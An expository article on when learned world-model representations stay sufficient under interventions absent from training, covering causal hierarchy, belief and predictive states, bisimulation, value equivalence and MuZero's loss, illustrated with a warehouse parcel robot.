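# World-model representations that stay sufficient under interventions not seen in training

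## World models, policies and interventions

A world model is a learned system that keeps an internal state and predicts how its environment changes, especially under actions. Robots, game-playing programs and driving systems use world models to compare courses of action in simulation before taking one. The idea goes back decades in control engineering, but its modern form dates from 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber compressed images of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 numbers and trained a second network to predict how those numbers change. An agent could then train in the predicted environment and apply what it learned to the actual task (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, *World Models*, 2026).

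Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Critiques of World Models* that a world model should simulate all the possibilities an agent could act on. Compression makes this difficult. A representation of 32 numbers cannot hold everything in an image, and compression is meant to drop detail that will never matter. But whether a detail matters depends on what the agent does later, and a model trained on one way of behaving has evidence only about that behaviour.

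### The parts of a world model

At each step t, a robot carrying parcels across a warehouse receives an observation o_t from its sensors and takes an action a_t, such as a steering or braking command. Its history is h_t = (o_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}, o_t). An encoder φ maps this growing history to a latent state of fixed size, z_t = φ(h_t), which is the model's representation of the situation. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns against confusing z with the true state of the environment, s. The true state includes the weight of the parcel on the tray even if no sensor registers it, while z contains only what the encoder has computed from the history, and the two need not match one to one.

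A dynamics model then predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, p(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t). Repeatedly feeding its output back in with a new action produces a rollout, a simulated future of many steps. Many systems add a decoder that turns latent states back into observations, so that people can look at the simulated future and the training process can compare it with the real one.

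A policy is a rule for choosing actions, given the history or the latent state. A reward is a number that scores how well the agent is doing. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps both outside the world model, since a planner can pair the same predictions with a different goal. But the policy that drove the robot while it collected its records, called the training policy, still affects the model's data because it determined which actions those records contain. Some models learn from video alone and take no action as input, and Zhu notes that such a model implicitly averages over whatever behaviour its data show.

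Designers differ over what the latent state has to predict. PlaNet and Dreamer train the encoder with a decoder that reconstructs the observation pixel by pixel. Models built on the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predict the next latent state instead of pixels. As Zhu points out, an encoder that maps every history to the same constant would make that prediction perfect but useless, so designers have to add something to prevent it. Reward-trained models discard the most information from the observation. MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, predicts rewards, expected future rewards and promising moves, and never reconstructs an observation.

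### Seeing, doing and imagining

Suppose the robot's parcels are light or heavy with equal probability. A label shows whether a parcel is light or heavy, but the camera sees the label only at pickup. The training policy always drives gently, and parcels never topple under gentle driving. Under hard braking, a heavy parcel topples with probability 0.9 and a light one with probability 0.1.

An observer of this warehouse might ask whether the parcel will still be upright at the end of the aisle if the robot, now halfway down, keeps driving as it always does. The observer can answer this from the records, in which the parcel always stays upright. A planner asks what will happen if the robot brakes hard now. After a trip on which the robot did brake hard and a parcel fell, an investigator may ask whether that parcel would have stayed upright on that trip if the robot had braked more softly.

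These are examples of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) names the levels association, intervention and counterfactual, and matches them to seeing, doing and looking back. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives the usual notation. Association is P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x occurred. Intervention is P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that someone sets x from outside rather than letting its usual causes produce it. A counterfactual is the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened.

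P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) can differ even with unlimited data, for instance when a hidden factor influences both the action and its outcome (confounding). The parcel records have a simpler problem. They contain no hard braking, so they cannot be used to estimate how often parcels topple after it. *AnyGoal* (2026) shows how weakly such records constrain a model. If the training policy always takes the same action in a given state, the state alone determines what comes next in the data, so a model can ignore its action input and still reach zero training error. It goes wrong only when a tester pairs a familiar state with a familiar action that the policy never took there. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) states the general point as a proposition that accurate prediction of observed transitions does not identify what other actions would have done,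 unless the designer adds interventions or further assumptions.

Counterfactual questions require more information than interventional ones. The standard method is to infer the unseen circumstances from what actually happened (perhaps the parcel sat off-centre, or the floor had a bump), replace the action, and run the same mechanism forward under those circumstances. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) sets out these three steps for self-driving cars. Answers at a lower level of the hierarchy do not in general determine answers at a higher one.

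A variation on the parcel example shows why. Suppose that a hard swerve, like hard braking, topples a heavy parcel with probability 0.9. In one warehouse, a tenth of the heavy parcels sit squarely on the tray and survive either manoeuvre. In a second warehouse, a tenth survive only braking and a different tenth survive only swerving. Braking or swerving with fresh heavy parcels gives the same 0.9 in both warehouses, however many trials are run. But if a heavy parcel stayed upright under braking, a swerve would certainly not have toppled it in the first warehouse and certainly would have in the second. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robot arms, gives the general result that two models can agree on the outcome probabilities of every action and still disagree about the effect of switching actions in an individual case. A counterfactual world model therefore has to represent how the outcomes of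 different actions are related, as well as predicting the outcome of each action separately as an ordinary world model does.

That extra burden can be worth taking on in a noisy environment. An ordinary world model simulates new chance events for each alternative future, and these can obscure the effect of the action. *Look Back* (2026) instead keeps the chance events that occurred and changes only what the action would have changed. According to the paper, this is easier to learn and gives better policies than ordinary world models when the effects of actions are more predictable than the rest of the environment. This argument for the harder question does not apply when the surroundings are regular and the effects of actions are uncertain.

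Much of the literature uses the word "counterfactual" loosely. Zidan and colleagues illustrate counterfactual reasoning with the question "What would happen if I turned left instead of right?", but this asks about an intervention, because neither turn has happened yet. Planning only requires answers to interventional questions. The parcel robot, for example, needs to predict what hard braking would do to the parcel now on its tray.

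### What an intervention can change

An intervention on the robot may be a new sequence of actions, a change in a mechanism of the warehouse, or a direct edit to the state.

The most common unseen interventions are new action sequences. The action itself may be new, as with hard braking for a robot that has only driven gently, or familiar actions may occur in a new order and setting. *Do-JEPA* (2026) describes a concrete way to study such cases by saving a simulator's state, setting the action to a chosen value, and running the simulator forward. Running it twice from the same saved state, with the same noise but different actions, isolates the action's effect. Chu and colleagues require a related property, intervention sensitivity, of any model meant for multi-step simulation: when the actions change, the predicted future should change stably and in a sensible direction. They list this separately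 from the requirement that long rollouts stay coherent, because a model can produce smooth, believable futures that hardly respond to its input actions.

A changed mechanism alters the rule by which causes produce effects. If someone glues a rubber mat to the robot's tray, a heavy parcel might topple under hard braking with probability 0.4 instead of 0.9. Toppling still depends on weight and braking, but by a different rule. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) calls this kind of change a soft intervention. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, as when an engineer overrides the policy and sets the brake by hand. No label can supply the missing information about the mat, so a robot that remembers the weight of every parcel will still predict 0.9 until its dynamics model receives that information.

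A direct edit changes a fact about the present situation but not the rules. Suppose a worker opens a heavy parcel mid-route and takes out most of its contents. To predict the effect of hard braking now, a modeller would want to overwrite the weight in the latent state z and run the dynamics model from there. This works only if z carries the weight in a form that the dynamics model uses. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) distinguishes information that an analyst can read out of a hidden state from information that changes the model's later predictions when altered. It also investigates whether a compact edit to a trained model can start and sustain a rollout of the altered situation.

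Papers differ on where to draw the line between state and mechanism. *Do-JEPA* counts mass, friction and moment of inertia as mechanisms. *World Editing* (2026), which covers changes to game-like worlds, separates edits to the properties of existing things from edits to the rules that govern them, and a parcel's weight would be a property. That is the more natural reading for the robot, because weight varies from parcel to parcel while the way weight and braking combine stays fixed. The choice affects what a test can show, because a model that still works when the mass changes may have read the mass from its latent state or may have the different ability to generalize to physics not seen in training.

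### The cost of forgetting the label

In the original warehouse, with no mat and no meddling worker, we assume that the sensors register nothing that depends on weight under gentle driving. One encoder keeps the label in z after pickup. Another drops it, so a light and a heavy parcel lead to the same latent state. Both support perfect predictions for the rest of every training trip, since the parcel stays upright whatever it weighs, so no amount of further gentle driving would distinguish the two encoders.

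Then the robot has to brake hard. The training data contain no hard braking, so they don't determine what the dynamics model predicts for it. Even if an engineer supplies the correct toppling rates, 0.9 for heavy parcels and 0.1 for light ones, the model can apply the right rate to each parcel only if z contains the label. Otherwise, its best prediction is the average, 0.5, for every parcel.

Log loss measures the difference. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened, in nats, and lower is better. A constant prediction of 0.5 has a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats on every parcel, whether or not it topples. With the label, the prediction for a heavy parcel has a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats in the nine cases out of ten where the parcel topples and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 nats in the remaining one. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325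 nats, and by symmetry it is the same for light parcels. Forgetting the label therefore raises the expected loss by 0.368 nats per parcel, which is exactly the information that the label carries about toppling under hard braking.

The prediction of 0.5 is also correct on average, because half of all parcels topple under hard braking, so a tester who compared only the predicted and overall rates would miss the fault. But an operator willing to accept a toppling risk of 0.2 should let the robot brake hard with light parcels and forbid it with heavy ones. Given a prediction of 0.5 for every parcel, the operator forbids hard braking for both. Retraining the dynamics model does not help, because its input is the same for light and heavy parcels, and the camera will not capture the label again on that trip.

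Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Viable World Models*, built simulated scenes with much the same structure. In one, a ball rolls down a ramp into a small tower whose blocks may be wood or steel. In another, a robot arm pushes a freestanding wall along a fixed path while the floor friction or the height of contact varies between runs, so the wall sometimes slides and sometimes tips over. Video-generating models produced continuations that looked coherent but broke the laws of contact, and plans made with latent models could look plausible but be physically infeasible. The researchers attribute these failures more to the training objective than to any one architecture, since different physical systems can produce the same observations and still respond differently to a push. They acknowledge that rich interventions or strong physical assumptions may make it possible to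 recover the right system. Their scenes pose a harder problem than the parcels do because the decisive quantity may never show in the image, whereas the parcel robot's encoder discarded a weight that was visible at pickup.

Storing the whole history loses nothing, but it gives up the compression for which people build encoders, and Kim argues that extra detail can do harm when it uses up limited capacity on things irrelevant to action. A sufficient representation merges two histories only when they give the same predictions under every intervention of interest, so it would keep the label but could discard the colour of the tape. In the warehouse, an encoder that keeps the label has exactly the same training loss as one that drops it, so a learner might keep the label by luck. What could make a learner keep it reliably, when nothing in its experience has depended on it?

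## What it means for a representation to be sufficient

Whether dropping the label was a mistake depends on how the model will later be used. A robot that only drives gently does not need the label. A definition of sufficiency therefore has to start from a list of interventions.

### Sufficiency for a stated class

Let I be an intervention class, for example every sequence of gentle and hard braking over the next ten steps. An encoder φ is sufficient for I if, for any two histories h and h′,

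φ(h) = φ(h′) implies P(outcome | h, do(i)) = P(outcome | h′, do(i)) for every i in I.

A representation z is sufficient if some function of z and the intervention i gives the right probabilities of the outcome for every history. The outcome is the sequence of observations that follows, and also the rewards if the designer counts them. The function only has to exist, and a particular dynamics model may not have learned it.

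An encoder that drops the label is therefore sufficient if I contains only gentle driving, but not if it also contains hard braking.

A representation z is sufficient if it supports the same predictions as the full history, even when the history lacks relevant information. Suppose the label was smudged and the camera could not read it. The best prediction from the full history is then 0.5, and an encoder that supports this prediction is sufficient even though the parcel is either heavy or light.

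*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) expresses the same idea with tests. A test pairs an action sequence, such as "brake hard, then coast", with an event that the resulting observations may or may not satisfy, such as "the parcel has fallen". Two histories are behaviourally distinguishable if some test has a different probability after each. An encoder is sufficient for all action sequences exactly when it never maps two distinguishable histories to the same representation.

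### Largest error and average error

No learned encoder meets the condition exactly. For an approximate version, let q(z, i) be the model's predicted distribution of outcomes, and measure its distance from the true distribution by the largest difference in the probability of any event. The representation is sufficient up to ε if some q stays within ε of the truth for every history and every i in I. If two histories share a state, their true outcome distributions under the same intervention can then differ by at most 2ε, so light and heavy parcels cannot share a state if ε is below 0.4.

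Training normally minimises the error averaged over the situations and actions that the training policy produced, and this average can be far smaller than the error on a rare action. Suppose the policy brakes hard at one step in a thousand, and at those steps a model without the label predicts toppling with probability 0.5, which is wrong by 0.4. If the model is correct at every other step, its average error is only 0.0004. More generally, if an intervention makes up a share p of the training steps and the average error is δ, the error on that intervention can be as high as δ/p. When p is zero, the average error puts no bound on the error for that intervention.

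Control theorists judge a representation by its largest error when a rare mistake is unacceptable. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) defines an approximate information state, a compressed memory that predicts almost as well as the full one. The definition uses sets of possible outcomes instead of probabilities. For every value of the full memory and every action, the costs and next states possible given the compressed memory must lie within ε of those possible given the full memory. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that a planner using such a state loses only a bounded amount of performance. But its learning example is a toy problem, and it leaves open how to train neural networks to meet the condition in realistic problems.

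### Belief states and predictive states

The classical sufficient state is the belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state given the history so far. It is defined for a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model that specifies the hidden states, the probabilities of moving between them under each action, and the probabilities of sensor readings. Bayes' rule updates the belief state at every step.

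The parcel with the smudged label is heavy or light with probability 0.5 each. The robot brakes hard and the parcel stays upright. Under hard braking, a heavy parcel stays upright with probability 0.1 and a light one with probability 0.9, so the joint probabilities are 0.05 and 0.45. Dividing each by their sum gives a new belief of 0.1 for heavy and 0.9 for light. This belief is sufficient for all action sequences, because the probability of any future is the average of its probabilities under each hidden state, weighted by the belief.

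The method depends on having the right hidden states and the right probabilities. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh (2002) proposed replacing hidden states with predictions of things the agent can observe. Their predictive state representation (PSR) lists the probabilities of a few chosen tests, from which the probability of every other test can be calculated. In their version, a test specifies one exact observation for each action.

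In the float/reset example, a system has five positions in a row. A "float" action moves it one place left or right at random, and a "reset" action sends it to the right-hand end. The sensor shows 1 if the system was already at that end when it was reset, and 0 otherwise. The probability that a reset shows 1 is 1 immediately after another reset, 0.5 after one or two floats, and 0.375 after three or four, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. A memory of fixed length cannot track this probability, because any number of floats may have passed since the last reset. A belief state can track it with five probabilities, one for each position. A predictive state representation (PSR) needs the probabilities of only two tests, "reset and see 1" and "float, see 0, then reset and see 1", although updating them requires a nonlinear rule.

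The example also shows that sufficiency depends on the class. If the training policy only floats, every observation is zero, and a constant state is sufficient for the class of all float sequences. Once the class includes resets, the state must track the number of floats since the last reset.

*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) describes a system as an infinite matrix with a row for every history, a column for every test, and the test's probability given that history in each cell. A set of linearly independent columns whose linear combinations produce all the others gives the tests for a PSR with a linear update. The number of tests required is the rank of the matrix, which Littman and colleagues had shown never exceeds the number of hidden states in the smallest POMDP that models the system. The rank is five for the float and reset system. An encoder that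 is sufficient for all action sequences may merge two histories only if their rows are identical.

A predictive state representation (PSR) can predict every future observation and still fail to predict rewards. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) gives the example of an agent that carries loads along a corridor of five cells. The agent sees whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between, but not whether it is carrying a load. It earns a reward for picking up a load when empty and for delivering one when loaded. Future observations depend only on the agent's position, so a PSR predicts them perfectly without recording whether the agent is loaded, and it therefore can't predict the reward. Requiring the state to predict rewards as well as observations fixes this.

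### States built around reward

In reinforcement learning, bisimulation usually merges two states if every action gives them the same expected reward and the same probabilities of moving into each group of merged states. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to histories and gives two definitions of an information state. Both require it to give the expected reward. One also requires it to predict its own next value. The other instead requires it to predict the next observation and be computable step by step from its previous value.

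*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) orders these notions by fineness. One encoder is at least as fine as another if it merges only histories that the other also merges. States that predict observations and rewards are the finest, followed by bisimulation, states that keep only optimal values, and states that keep only the best action. A PSR without rewards does not fit into this order because it can lose the reward while keeping details irrelevant to it.

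| Kind of state | Two histories may share a state only if they agree on | What it may discard |
|---|---|---|
| Belief state | the probability of each hidden state | how the history led to that belief |
| Predictive state | the probability of every test | rewards that do not show in the observations |
| Bisimulation | expected reward and next-state probabilities for every action | observations unrelated to reward |
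| Optimal values | the best total reward achievable after each action | when and how the reward arrives |
| Optimal action | the action to take | how good or bad each action is |

If the robot is rewarded only for speed, bisimulation may drop both the tape colour and the weight, because toppling a parcel does not reduce the reward. The resulting state still predicts rewards correctly for every action sequence, but an operator cannot use it to predict whether a parcel will fall. If the robot is rewarded for upright delivery, a state that preserves exact optimal values keeps the label, because hard braking has a lower value with a heavy parcel. A state that keeps only the best action can drop the label, since gentle driving is best for both heavy and light parcels. Value equivalence demands even less of the model and belongs with the question of what reward maximisation requires.

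### From action sequences to policies

A planner rarely follows a fixed list of actions. It may brake a little, look at the parcel, and then decide how to continue. A state that is sufficient for every fixed action sequence is also sufficient for all policies that respond to observations in this way, but predicting only the next observation would not be enough.

Predicting one step ahead is not enough if, for example, hard braking loosens a strap and the parcel topples only at the following step. The next observation is then the same for light and heavy parcels whatever the robot does, so an encoder that has to predict only that observation may merge them. Two steps ahead, the toppling probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Ni and colleagues note that one-step prediction extends to many steps when each observation shows the full state, but not in general under partial observability. A recursive encoder,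 which computes the next z from the old z, the action and the new observation, cannot merge the two parcels, because they would stay merged after the strap loosened and it could then no longer predict the next observation correctly.

For the proof, take two histories h and h′ with the same latent state z. Let τ = (a_t, o_{t+1}, …, a_{t+k−1}, o_{t+k}) be one possible continuation of k steps, and write τ_j for its first j steps. A policy π chooses each action from z and from what has happened since, perhaps at random. The probability of the whole continuation is a product over j from 0 to k−1:

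P_π(τ | h) = ∏ π(a_{t+j} | z, τ_j) × P(o_{t+j+1} | h, τ_j, do(a_{t+j})).

The policy's factors are the same for h and h′, because they contain only z and τ_j. By the chain rule of probability, the remaining factors multiply to

P(o_{t+1}, …, o_{t+k} | h, do(a_t, …, a_{t+k−1})),

since a later action cannot change an earlier observation. This is the probability of the same observations under a fixed action sequence, and by assumption it is the same for h and h′. Every continuation therefore has the same probability after both histories. Adding up the continuations in which the parcel topples gives the same toppling probability too.

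For example, consider the rule "brake moderately, then release if the parcel wobbles and brake hard if it does not". Suppose the parcel wobbles and then topples with probability 0.05 under moderate braking followed by release, and topples without having wobbled with probability 0.20 under moderate braking followed by hard braking. The rule then topples the parcel with probability 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, and both terms come from fixed action sequences.

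The proof assumes that the policy uses no information about the situation beyond what h contains. A human driver who felt the weight of a parcel while loading it would brake differently if it were heavy, so her braking would carry information that is missing from h. Because of this confounding, the factors in the product would no longer be the effects of setting the action from outside.

When a representation is only approximately sufficient, an error that is small for every fixed sequence of actions can be large for a policy that reacts to observations. Suppose a parcel shifts to one of 100 equally likely angles, and the robot then chooses one of 100 steering corrections. Light and heavy parcels behave alike unless the correction matches the angle, in which case the heavy one always falls and the light one never does. A fixed correction matches the angle one time in 100, so a representation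 that merges the two kinds of parcel ignores a difference of only 0.01 in the probability of falling. Under a policy that reads the angle and picks the matching correction, the difference is 1. Requiring a small error after every possible history, as the worst-case definition above does, avoids this problem. With a recursive encoder, if the error in each next-observation prediction is at most ε, the error over k steps is then at most kε, whatever the policy.

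### Changed mechanisms

The proof also assumes that the warehouse stays the same. Suppose the robot pushes boxes into a loading bay. Cardboard and plastic boxes of equal weight slide equally well on dry concrete, so every sequence of pushes has the same outcome probabilities for both. An encoder that is sufficient for all action sequences on the dry floor may therefore merge them. If a pipe then bursts and wets the concrete, a plastic box skids past its mark with probability 0.7 and a cardboard one with probability 0.1.

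The dry-floor probabilities did not rule this out. Wetting the floor changes the interventional kernel (the probabilities of the next state when the action is set from outside), and two boxes that were equivalent under the old kernel no longer are. In the earlier rubber-mat example, a robot that remembered every parcel's weight lacked only the new rule. Here, even if an engineer supplied the full wet-floor rule, the model could not apply it, because z does not distinguish plastic from cardboard. With equal numbers of each, its best prediction is 0.4 for every box.

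To cover such cases, the class has to pair each action sequence with each state of the floor. The definition stays the same, but a sufficient encoder now has to encode the box's material, even though the material affected nothing the robot has seen on the dry floor.

### What reconstruction adds

Many designers train the encoder to reconstruct the current observation, hoping that z will hold everything important. This works in a fully observed environment because the observation is the complete state. Ni and colleagues prove that, in this setting, reconstruction implies correct prediction of observations, rewards and next latent states.

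Under partial observability, a state that can reconstruct the current observation may still lack information needed to predict later ones. Halfway down the aisle, when the label is out of view, a decoder can redraw the camera image perfectly from a state that no longer contains the label. Prediction does not imply reconstruction either. If a warehouse lamp flickers at random, a state can be enough to predict that the lamp will be on half the time without recording whether it is on now.

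If z predicts the next latent state and each latent state decodes to one observation, z also predicts the next observation. Conversely, a recursive encoder that predicts the next observation can predict its own next state. Reconstruction rules out the useless constant encoder, but it also forces z to record unwanted details such as the lamp.

These results assume correct predictions for every history and every action. A training loss covers only the histories and actions in the data, so even with reconstruction, the loss on the gentle-driving records does not increase if the encoder discards the label after pickup.

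### Kim's three propositions

Kim groups world models by the role of their latent state, such as prediction, planning or memory. He then relates the kinds of sufficiency behind these roles in three propositions, all based on established theory. The first is that an exact belief state, together with known transition, observation and reward models, is enough to predict future observations and to compute optimal values for any reward that depends on the hidden state. This result takes the set of hidden states as given. In the wet-floor example, someone modelling a dry warehouse has no reason to include the box's material among the hidden states, and a belief over the remaining states cannot recover it.

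Kim's second proposition is that a state sufficient for predicting observations may not be sufficient for control, as in the corridor with the unseen load. It is sufficient for both if rewards count among the outcomes and the predictions hold for every action sequence. His third proposition, discussed in the previous section, is that predicting passively observed transitions does not identify the effects of other actions. Both problems arise when the definition of sufficiency omits an outcome that matters or an intervention that someone will later make.

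He also pairs each proposition with a common evaluation mistake. Researchers may take accurate short-horizon prediction as evidence that a model tracks the hidden state, when a test with occluded objects or delayed cues would show that it doesn't. They may take good video prediction as evidence of planning ability, or a high likelihood for passive continuations as evidence about interventions.

### The smallest model for an unknown agent

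The class of all action sequences is the easiest case for working out how much an encoder may discard. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) approaches this question through the testing of AI systems. An operator wants to run an AI agent in a simulated world before releasing it, as efficiently as possible and without assuming anything about how the agent chooses its actions. The simulator only has to reproduce the probabilities of the outcomes the agent would receive under every action sequence, which the paper calls the interface. By the policy proof, a simulator that reproduces the interface is accurate for any agent, however capable, that has no other source of information about the simulated world.

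The obvious way to shrink such a simulator is to merge bisimilar states, meaning states with the same outcome probabilities and the same chances of moving into each merged group. But the result depends on the starting model and may not be the smallest possible, because merging removes only states that behave identically. A state may also be redundant if its outcome probabilities are a linear combination of those of several others, even though no single state matches it. Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm for finding the smallest ordinary model, even when there is a model that passes their test for being smallest.

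Allowing negative "probabilities" inside the model removes the obstacle, and simple linear algebra then reduces the number of states to the minimum. The outcome probabilities are still correct, but the internal states are no longer events that occur with some frequency, so the operator cannot sample a path through them or inspect what the simulated world was doing when the agent misbehaved. The paper emphasises this trade-off between efficiency and interpretability.

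This problem does not arise for models whose state contains only information from the past. For these models, merging always leads to the same smallest model, called the ε-transducer (the ε is part of the name, not an error bound). Its states group histories that have the same outcome probabilities under every future action sequence, so they are the coarsest states that satisfy the definition above for that class. Because an encoder computes z from the history, the coarsest z that is sufficient for all action sequences is also unique, apart from the names of its states.

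The ε-transducer can still be large. In the float and reset system, a simulator can draw the hidden position at random, so it needs only five states. An encoder cannot see the hidden position and must track the number of floats since the last reset, because each number leads to different predictions. The ε-transducer therefore has infinitely many states. The result also covers only the mechanisms in the interface. A simulator reduced to the interface of a dry warehouse may have merged cardboard and plastic boxes, so an operator could not use it to test how the agent copes with a wet floor.

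### The cost of a larger class

Adding interventions to a class can only reduce what an encoder may discard. If J contains every intervention in I, two histories that agree under all of J also agree under all of I, so any representation sufficient for J is sufficient for I. A representation sufficient for I may not be sufficient for J. For gentle driving on a dry floor, one state can serve for all parcels at a given point in the aisle. Adding hard braking splits that state into two by weight, and adding a wet floor splits each of those into two by material. With n independent yes-or-no properties, each relevant to some intervention in the class, the encoder needs 2^n states, or n bits of memory.

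The class of interventions has no natural limit. The encoder could discard the colour of the tape until someone installs a gate that rejects parcels with blue tape. For almost any recorded difference between two histories, an engineer could build a mechanism whose behaviour depends on it. If the class contains every such mechanism, no two different histories can share a state, and the only sufficient representation is the history itself. Even the full history omits facts that the sensors never registered. At the other extreme, if the class is empty, a constant encoder is sufficient.

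Nayebi remarks that theorems deriving internal states from an agent's competence do not show that the agent must keep distinctions its goals never test. Calling a representation "sufficient for everything" is therefore meaningless unless we specify the class of interventions, including which mechanisms may change and which actions the agent may take.

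## Why maximising reward in one environment does not require it

An agent can earn the maximum reward in one environment without a good representation. Engineers rarely write down an intervention class, and usually train the agent to maximise a reward in the hope that this requires a good representation. Suppose the parcel robot earns 1 for every parcel that arrives upright and 0 for every parcel that topples. Parcels never topple under gentle driving, so a robot that always drives gently earns 1 every time, and no policy can earn more. The best action and its expected reward are the same for light and heavy parcels, so the robot can earn just as much with an encoder that drops the label, even though that encoder cannot support predictions about hard braking.

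The example works because gentle driving is best for both kinds of parcel. If the best action depended on weight, a robot without the label would lose reward. Maximising reward therefore requires a representation to keep only some distinctions, and the theory of value equivalence can be used to work out which.

### Value equivalence

The value of a state s under a policy π, written v_π(s), is the total reward that the agent can expect from s onwards if it follows π. Each further step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1. Planners compute values with the Bellman operator, which takes any function v that assigns numbers to states and looks one step ahead:

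T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)].

The policy supplies the action a, and the model supplies the reward r and the next state s′. Repeating the operation leads to v_π from any starting function.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if T_π v is the same under both models for every π in Π and every v in V. A model that is value equivalent to the environment can replace it in any calculation that uses only those policies and functions.

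In the parcel robot example, suppose the rest of the aisle is one step, there is no discounting, and v is 1 if the parcel ends upright and 0 if it has toppled. If Π contains only "always drive gently", the true update is 1 for every parcel, and a model that treats light and heavy parcels alike reproduces it. Adding the policy "always brake hard" excludes that model, because the true updates under that policy are 0.1 for heavy parcels and 0.9 for light ones, and the model gives the same number for both. Adding functions to V also excludes models. If toppled parcels always fall forwards, a model in which they fall backwards passes as long as v is 0 for every toppled parcel, but fails once V includes a function that gives the two directions different numbers.

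Each pair of a policy and a function adds an equation that the model must satisfy, so larger sets can only shrink the class of acceptable models. Grimm and colleagues also bound how fast it shrinks. If the rewards are known, the transition probabilities for |S| states and |A| actions contain (|S| − 1)|S||A| free numbers. With m independent policies and k independent functions, the class has dimension at most

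|S|(|S||A| − mk).

Policies are independent here if none can be built by combining the others state by state. With a single policy, m is 1 and k cannot exceed |S|, so with two or more actions the bound never reaches zero. The effects of actions that the policy does not take remain undetermined. When m equals |A| and k equals |S|, the bound is zero and only the true environment satisfies all the equations. The parcel robot needs only two policies to reach a bound of zero, "always drive gently" and "always brake hard", because the update of any other policy is a weighted average of theirs. If the designer's family of models does not include the true environment, no model in it satisfies all the equations.

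Even this strictest case concerns a single environment, so an exact model of the dry warehouse contains no rule for a wet floor.

### Proper value equivalence

A planner needs the values of policies, not arbitrary functions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore applies the Bellman operator k times instead of once and lets k go to infinity. In that limit, the starting function no longer affects the result, and the condition reduces to ṽ_π = v_π for every policy π in Π, where ṽ_π is the value of π according to the model.

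If this holds for every deterministic policy, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. Without further information about the environment or the agent, requiring it for fewer policies would not guarantee that result, since an omitted policy might be the only optimal one.

Unlike the one-step version, proper value equivalence does not single out the true environment even when Π contains all policies. In a simulated four-room building, Grimm and colleagues found a model with many diagonal moves that the environment does not allow, but the errors cancelled, so every policy still had its correct value. They also prove that if states consist of two parts, x and y, and the values of all policies in Π depend only on x, a model can give y any dynamics and still be properly value equivalent.

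As with bisimulation, whether the parcel's weight matters depends on the reward. Under a reward for upright delivery, weight belongs to x, because the policy "always brake hard" has different values for light and heavy parcels. Under a reward for speed alone, weight belongs to y, and a model in which parcels change weight at random halfway down the aisle would still evaluate every policy correctly. But it would do so only for that reward, and if the operator starts rewarding upright delivery, the same model cannot evaluate hard braking.

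Values also leave out the spread of outcomes. Suppose parcels can arrive with any degree of damage, and a dented one earns 0.1. A model in which hard braking always dents a heavy parcel has the correct value, 0.1, although in reality nine parcels in ten topple and the tenth is unharmed. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove that, under continuity assumptions, some deterministic model can always match the expected next-step value in a random environment. Such a model suits a designer who wants simplicity, but an operator could not use it to find out how often parcels fall.

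### MuZero's loss, term by term

MuZero is the best-known system built this way. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three networks, which are trained together. An encoder computes the first latent state, z⁰, and a dynamics network predicts each later state, z^k, along with a reward, r^k. A prediction network takes z^k and returns a value, v^k, and a policy, p^k, which gives a probability for each possible move. To choose a move, MuZero runs Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many action sequences in the learned model, revisits the promising ones most often, and averages the values it finds.

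For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, feeds the actions that the agent really took into the model for K steps (five in the original paper), and minimises

Σ_{k=0}^{K} [ℓ_r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + ℓ_v(G_{t+k}, v^k) + ℓ_p(π_{t+k}, p^k)] + c‖θ‖².

The first term compares the predicted reward with the observed reward u. The second compares the predicted value with a target G. In board games, G is the final result (−1, 0 or 1). In Atari games, it is the reward over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of what follows. The third term compares the predicted policy with π, the distribution over moves produced by the search. The last term penalises large network parameters θ. None of the terms requires the latent state to match the true state of the environment.

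In the gentle-driving records, every target is the same for light and heavy parcels. The reward is 1 on arrival, the value depends only on how far away arrival is, and the recommended action is always gentle driving, so dropping the label raises none of the loss terms. But MuZero collects its own data, so a robot trained this way would try hard braking early on, when keeping the label would lower the loss. Once the policy settles on gentle driving and new records replace the old ones, this advantage disappears and the encoder can lose the label again.

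Grimm and colleagues show that, with squared errors, no policy term and a smoothness assumption, minimising MuZero's loss also minimises an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. This result covers only the policy that is collecting the data, but their guarantee of optimal planning requires the equivalence to hold for all deterministic policies. When they added a loss for stored past policies, MuZero's median score over 57 Atari games rose by a small but significant amount.

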